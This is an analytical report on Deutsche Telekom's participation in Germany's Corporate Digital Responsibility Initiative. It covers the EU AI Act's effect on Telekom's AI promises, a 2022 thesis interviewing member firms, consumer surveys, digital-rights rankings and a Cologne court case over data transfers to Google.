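The EU's AI Act has turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. In 2018, Telekom promised to tell customers when they are communicating with an AI. Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to make this clear unless it is obvious, so the promise no longer counts as CDR. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that manipulates people or exploits certain vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. Telekom's promise on manipulative design is broader because it covers addictive designs and dark patterns even if they don't cause significant harm.

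The Act's rules on human oversight and on bias in training data apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules. Telekom's guidelines cover all its AI systems. Its promises to name a person responsible for each system and to keep the ability to switch it off therefore remain largely voluntary for everyday uses such as customer service chatbots.

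## What outside assessments found

The most detailed outside study of the CDR Initiative is a 2022 master's thesis, and nobody has published an independent audit of Telekom's measures reports. There is more outside evidence on Telekom as a company. Two international rankings rate its policies, and a consumer organisation took its German subsidiary to court over data transfers to Google. This evidence helps test Telekom's claims about itself, but it can't show whether the initiative's code changed anything, because none of it concerns the code.

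### Five companies on their own membership

The management scholars Michael Porter and Mark Kramer argue that companies do the most good when they pick social issues that fit their strategy. On this view, a fixed list of 15 goals wastes effort. Boin therefore asked whether the initiative was a farce, a "Frankenstein" or a future model, and examined whether membership had increased CDR in the member companies and what side effects the initiative had. Boin counted any increase as success, and justified this low standard by the initiative's youth.

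Seven experts answered. Five worked for member companies, including Weleda, which makes natural cosmetics and medicines and had joined in November 2021. The other two members at the time, the Otto Group and Zalando, did not take part. The remaining experts were Saskia Dörr, who has written two books on CDR, and Alexander Brink, the initiative's academic adviser.

| Company | Had membership increased CDR? | What the interviewee valued in the exchange |
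|---|---|---|
| BARMER | Yes | Learning how other members approach the subject |
| ING | No, a bank has to act on many points anyway | Ideas from other sectors, such as how to involve employees |
| Telefónica | No, measures were already planned or in place | Comparing notes on general topics such as staff training |
| Telekom | No direct answer | Cooperation and open exchange with other companies |
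| Weleda | No, strong measures were already in place | Nothing specific |

Annette Reuter, a senior expert in corporate responsibility, answered for Telekom by e-mail. She wrote that the company had been dealing with digitalisation for many years, and she called the exchange with other companies very positive. Asked about drawbacks, she replied that CDR was not just a task for individual companies. Boin found her language vague. Reuter did not say whether membership had made a difference. Telefónica and Weleda said it had not, and the reason they gave was also long experience.

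Boin still concluded that the initiative's effect was "almost certainly more than none". Boin counted later praise for the exchange as a sign of increased CDR, even from the representatives of ING and Telefónica, who had said no when asked about an increase. Boin quotes neither of them on a practice that their company changed as a result. Dörr, the only one of the seven with no tie to the initiative or a member, said that an increase could not be assumed at this early stage, because the members had been committed to CDR before they joined. She expected the promise to report to keep CDR high on their agenda, but the initiative later dropped the yearly reporting duty.

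Boin plausibly suggests that the code had only a small effect on the first signatories because they had helped to prepare it and probably wrote much of what they already did into it. This would fit Telekom, which already had its AI guidelines.

The interviews also give some idea of how much work membership involves. Maria Hinz of BARMER said that the meetings took a lot of time and that the report meant gathering information again and coordinating it with everyone. Markus Sardison of Telefónica thought the extra work was limited, since other corporate responsibility reports already supplied much of the material. For his company, the benefits outweighed the effort, partly because the ministry's involvement attracts attention.

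### A cautious verdict on thin evidence

In the conclusion, Boin writes that the initiative has "at least the potential" to be a future model, because joining is voluntary and all the duties concern digitalisation. In the abstract, Boin goes further and writes that it can be considered one. The more cautious claim fits the answers better.

Even that version rests on little evidence. Boin finished the thesis on 12 June 2022, about three weeks before the first measures reports came out, and so could not compare what the companies said with what they reported. Six of the seven experts worked for a member or advised the initiative. Boin tried and failed to interview a consumer organisation. The thesis is a useful record of what members thought in the first year, but it contains little about consumers, for whom the companies wrote the code.

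Less than a year after the signing, Brink, who had worked on the code himself, said it might have to be relaxed a little if too few companies joined. In the same interview he argued that an initiative that cost nothing and did not hurt would be useless. Dörr preferred to give companies practical tools and to build CDR into public support for digitalisation.

The initiative has since partly done both by easing the reporting duty and creating the development partnership for beginners, though nothing shows that either step resulted from these suggestions.

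### Studies of company reports

In a study funded by the federal labour ministry, Lautermann and Frick (2022) of the Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) in Berlin looked at CDR more broadly, across the sustainability reports of 62 large German companies. They identified six fields of digital responsibility (management, employees, products, the supply chain, society and the environmental effects of production), then checked how the companies dealt with each.

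Outside assessments concluded that companies should think harder about their role as users of other firms' digital services and use more digital means to account to stakeholders. They also called for political steering that involves many interest groups. The CDR Initiative took on its first consumer foundation only in 2026.

In the IÖW concept, Lautermann and Frick expect companies to work against the concentration of power in digital markets and to use their political influence responsibly. This matters for a company of Telekom's size, but none of the code's 15 goals covers market power or lobbying, so a member can report on every goal without mentioning either.

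The study's summary does not single out any company. But the same project also ranked sustainability reports, and IÖW's *CSR Reporting in Deutschland 2021* places Telekom's among the three best from large companies, alongside those of the retailer Rewe and the science and technology company Merck. Although the ranking covers the quality of reports rather than companies' conduct, it suggests that Telekom knows how to write a good report, which makes the lack of results in its measures reports harder to excuse.

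Two further studies provide only background. Merbecks (2023), in *Corporate digital responsibility (CDR) in Germany*, examined disclosures for 2020 by the 30 companies then in the DAX share index, including Telekom. That was the year before the code, so her results could serve as a baseline but cannot show its effect. Bowen and Nguyen (2023), in *Corporate Digital Responsibility (CDR) Reporting*, analysed the websites and reports of 100 European corporations to compare CDR reporting across industries. Like the IÖW, they studied what companies communicate, which may not reflect how well their practices work.

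### What consumers expect

Two surveys on digital responsibility come from the initiative's own side. According to the CDR Initiative, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,038 people in April 2021 for the consumer policy institute ConPolicy, which was working for the justice ministry. The results are representative of adults in Germany. The ministry announced them under the heading "A shortage of trust".

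The initiative published the second survey in October 2025. It called the survey representative but gave no sample size in its summary. About 70% of respondents saw disinformation, harm to mental health and the market power of some digital corporations as the main risks of digitalisation. 34% said they had already decided against a purchase because a company lacked digital responsibility. Respondents looked to the state more than to companies to make digitalisation serve everyone, and thought both had a lot of catching up to do.

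The 34% figure deserves some caution because the ministry and the initiative have an interest in showing that consumers care about CDR, and people do not always shop the way they tell pollsters they do. Respondents also wanted companies to back up their digital responsibility with staff training and independent audits. The code does not require such audits, so this result is awkward for the initiative and therefore more credible.

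Consumer advocates had asked for outside checks much earlier. *Evaluierung* (2021), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviewed government policy on AI and data. It argued that much of the distrust of algorithmic systems is justified, because outsiders cannot tell whether the systems obey the law or discriminate unfairly. It added that transparency, quality standards and independent control would also increase acceptance. The ministry's 2021 business case for CDR was similar, except that vzbv wanted trust to come from inspection.

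### How Telekom scores in rankings

Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology and telecoms companies on their published policies, comes closest to an outside check of the topics in Telekom's data entries. It assesses the parent company, the German operating company and three German services: prepaid mobile, contract mobile and fixed-line broadband. This fits the code's focus on consumers in Germany fairly well. In the 2026 edition, Ranking Digital Rights' *Deutsche Telekom AG* ranks Telekom fourth among telecoms companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* lists 12 telecoms companies, rated on 58 indicators, with Telefónica, the Spanish parent of another signatory, in first place.

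| Score | Telekom 2022 | Telekom 2026 | Telefónica 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 35% | 40% | 57% |
| Governance | 44% | 54% | 80% |
| Freedom of expression | 9% | 16% | 38% |
| Privacy | 49% | 52% | 60% |

Telekom had the second-highest privacy score of the 12 companies in both years. Its AI guidelines helped. In 2022, Ranking Digital Rights said Telekom was one of only two companies to earn any credit for making their policy on the use of algorithms accessible. It also noted that Telekom had promised regular, formal assessments of the risk of discrimination by its algorithms but had not explained the process in enough detail. The measures reports don't explain the Digital Ethics Assessment in enough detail either.

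By 2026, Telekom had extended its human rights commitments to AI and published a list of the partners that receive customer data. According to Ranking Digital Rights, Telekom's transparency about algorithms was still very limited, though better than most competitors'.

Telekom had become less clear about profiling. Its updated privacy policies no longer plainly guaranteed that targeted advertising is off by default, so customers can't be sure whether they have to opt in or opt out. The researchers also found no disclosure of whether Telekom infers sensitive characteristics of its users. This does not contradict Telekom's promise to avoid analyses that customers wouldn't expect, because that promise covers how Telekom uses data and doesn't specify what it infers. But the default setting for targeted advertising was still unclear to an outside reader two years after Telekom marked its profiling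 measures as implemented.

These scores measure disclosure, so a low score may reflect how little Telekom publishes rather than how it behaves. The rise from 35% to 40% does not show that the code worked, because part of it came from the end of StreamOn, a tariff option under which data from selected services did not count towards a customer's allowance. Telekom received full credit for its commitment to an open internet only after the European Court of Justice ruled against StreamOn in 2021 and the German regulator banned it in April 2022.

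Telekom does better in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark*, where it ranks third of 200 digital technology companies with 63.4 points out of 100. It scores 82.2 for sustainable value creation, but only 52.8 for digital skills and 51.1 for innovation. This benchmark mainly covers access to digital technology and the ability to use it, so the high rank doesn't contradict the 16% for freedom of expression.

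Deutsche Telekom's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* says that the World Benchmarking Alliance viewed the company's 2018 AI guidelines particularly positively. Such guidelines set a company apart for some time. The alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* says that only 44 of 200 companies had disclosed ethical principles for AI by March 2023. But publishing principles is only a first step, and the count does not show whether a company follows them.

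### The court case over Telekom's website

The strongest outside evidence on Telekom's conduct comes from a lawsuit that the consumer advice centre of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW) brought against Telekom Deutschland GmbH, the group's German subsidiary. The centre won in part before the Cologne Regional Court. According to its press release of 10 May 2023, *Telekom darf keine personenbezogenen Daten an Google-Server in die USA übermitteln*, telekom.de passed visitors' IP addresses and details of their browsers and devices to Google in the United States for advertising purposes.

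The European Court of Justice had ruled in 2020 that the US did not protect such data adequately. The Cologne court found that Telekom had not put sufficient safeguards in place, and that clicking "accept all" in the cookie banner was not explicit consent to the transfer.

Telekom appealed, arguing that the Google server stood in Frankfurt, that its contract was with Google's Irish company, and that it was not responsible for anything Google might later send to the US. It also said the site contacted Google only after a visitor agreed. The appeal court rejected these arguments and upheld the ban, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

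The court also prohibited two clauses in Telekom's privacy notice, in which Telekom had justified data transfers for analytics and marketing cookies under a rule for transfers necessary for a contract. The judges held that the cookies served Telekom's own commercial interests. Telekom said it had cited the wrong provision by mistake and had meant consent, but the ban did not depend on fault. The court allowed a further appeal on the transfers and the clauses.

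The consumer centre lost on its other complaints and had to pay 55% of the costs. It had objected to a cookie banner that offered "accept" and "settings" but no equally simple way to refuse. The first court thought the old banner broke the law, but dismissed the claim because it would have forced a particular design on Telekom. The appeal court dismissed it for a similar reason and left open whether refusing must be as easy as accepting.

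The centre also failed to win a general ban on passing credit agencies the contract data of customers who had done nothing wrong. Later case law partly supports Telekom on this point. In a separate case, *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025), the Federal Court of Justice held that preventing fraud can justify such transfers by a mobile operator.

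The lawsuit was about legal duties, which fall outside the initiative's definition of CDR, but it still bears on how far readers can rely on the measures reports. Telekom published its second report less than two months after the consumer centre announced the first ruling. In the entry on manipulative design, the company stated that it strictly follows the GDPR. The ruling was not yet final and Telekom disputed it, but an independent auditor would have had to ask Telekom about that statement.
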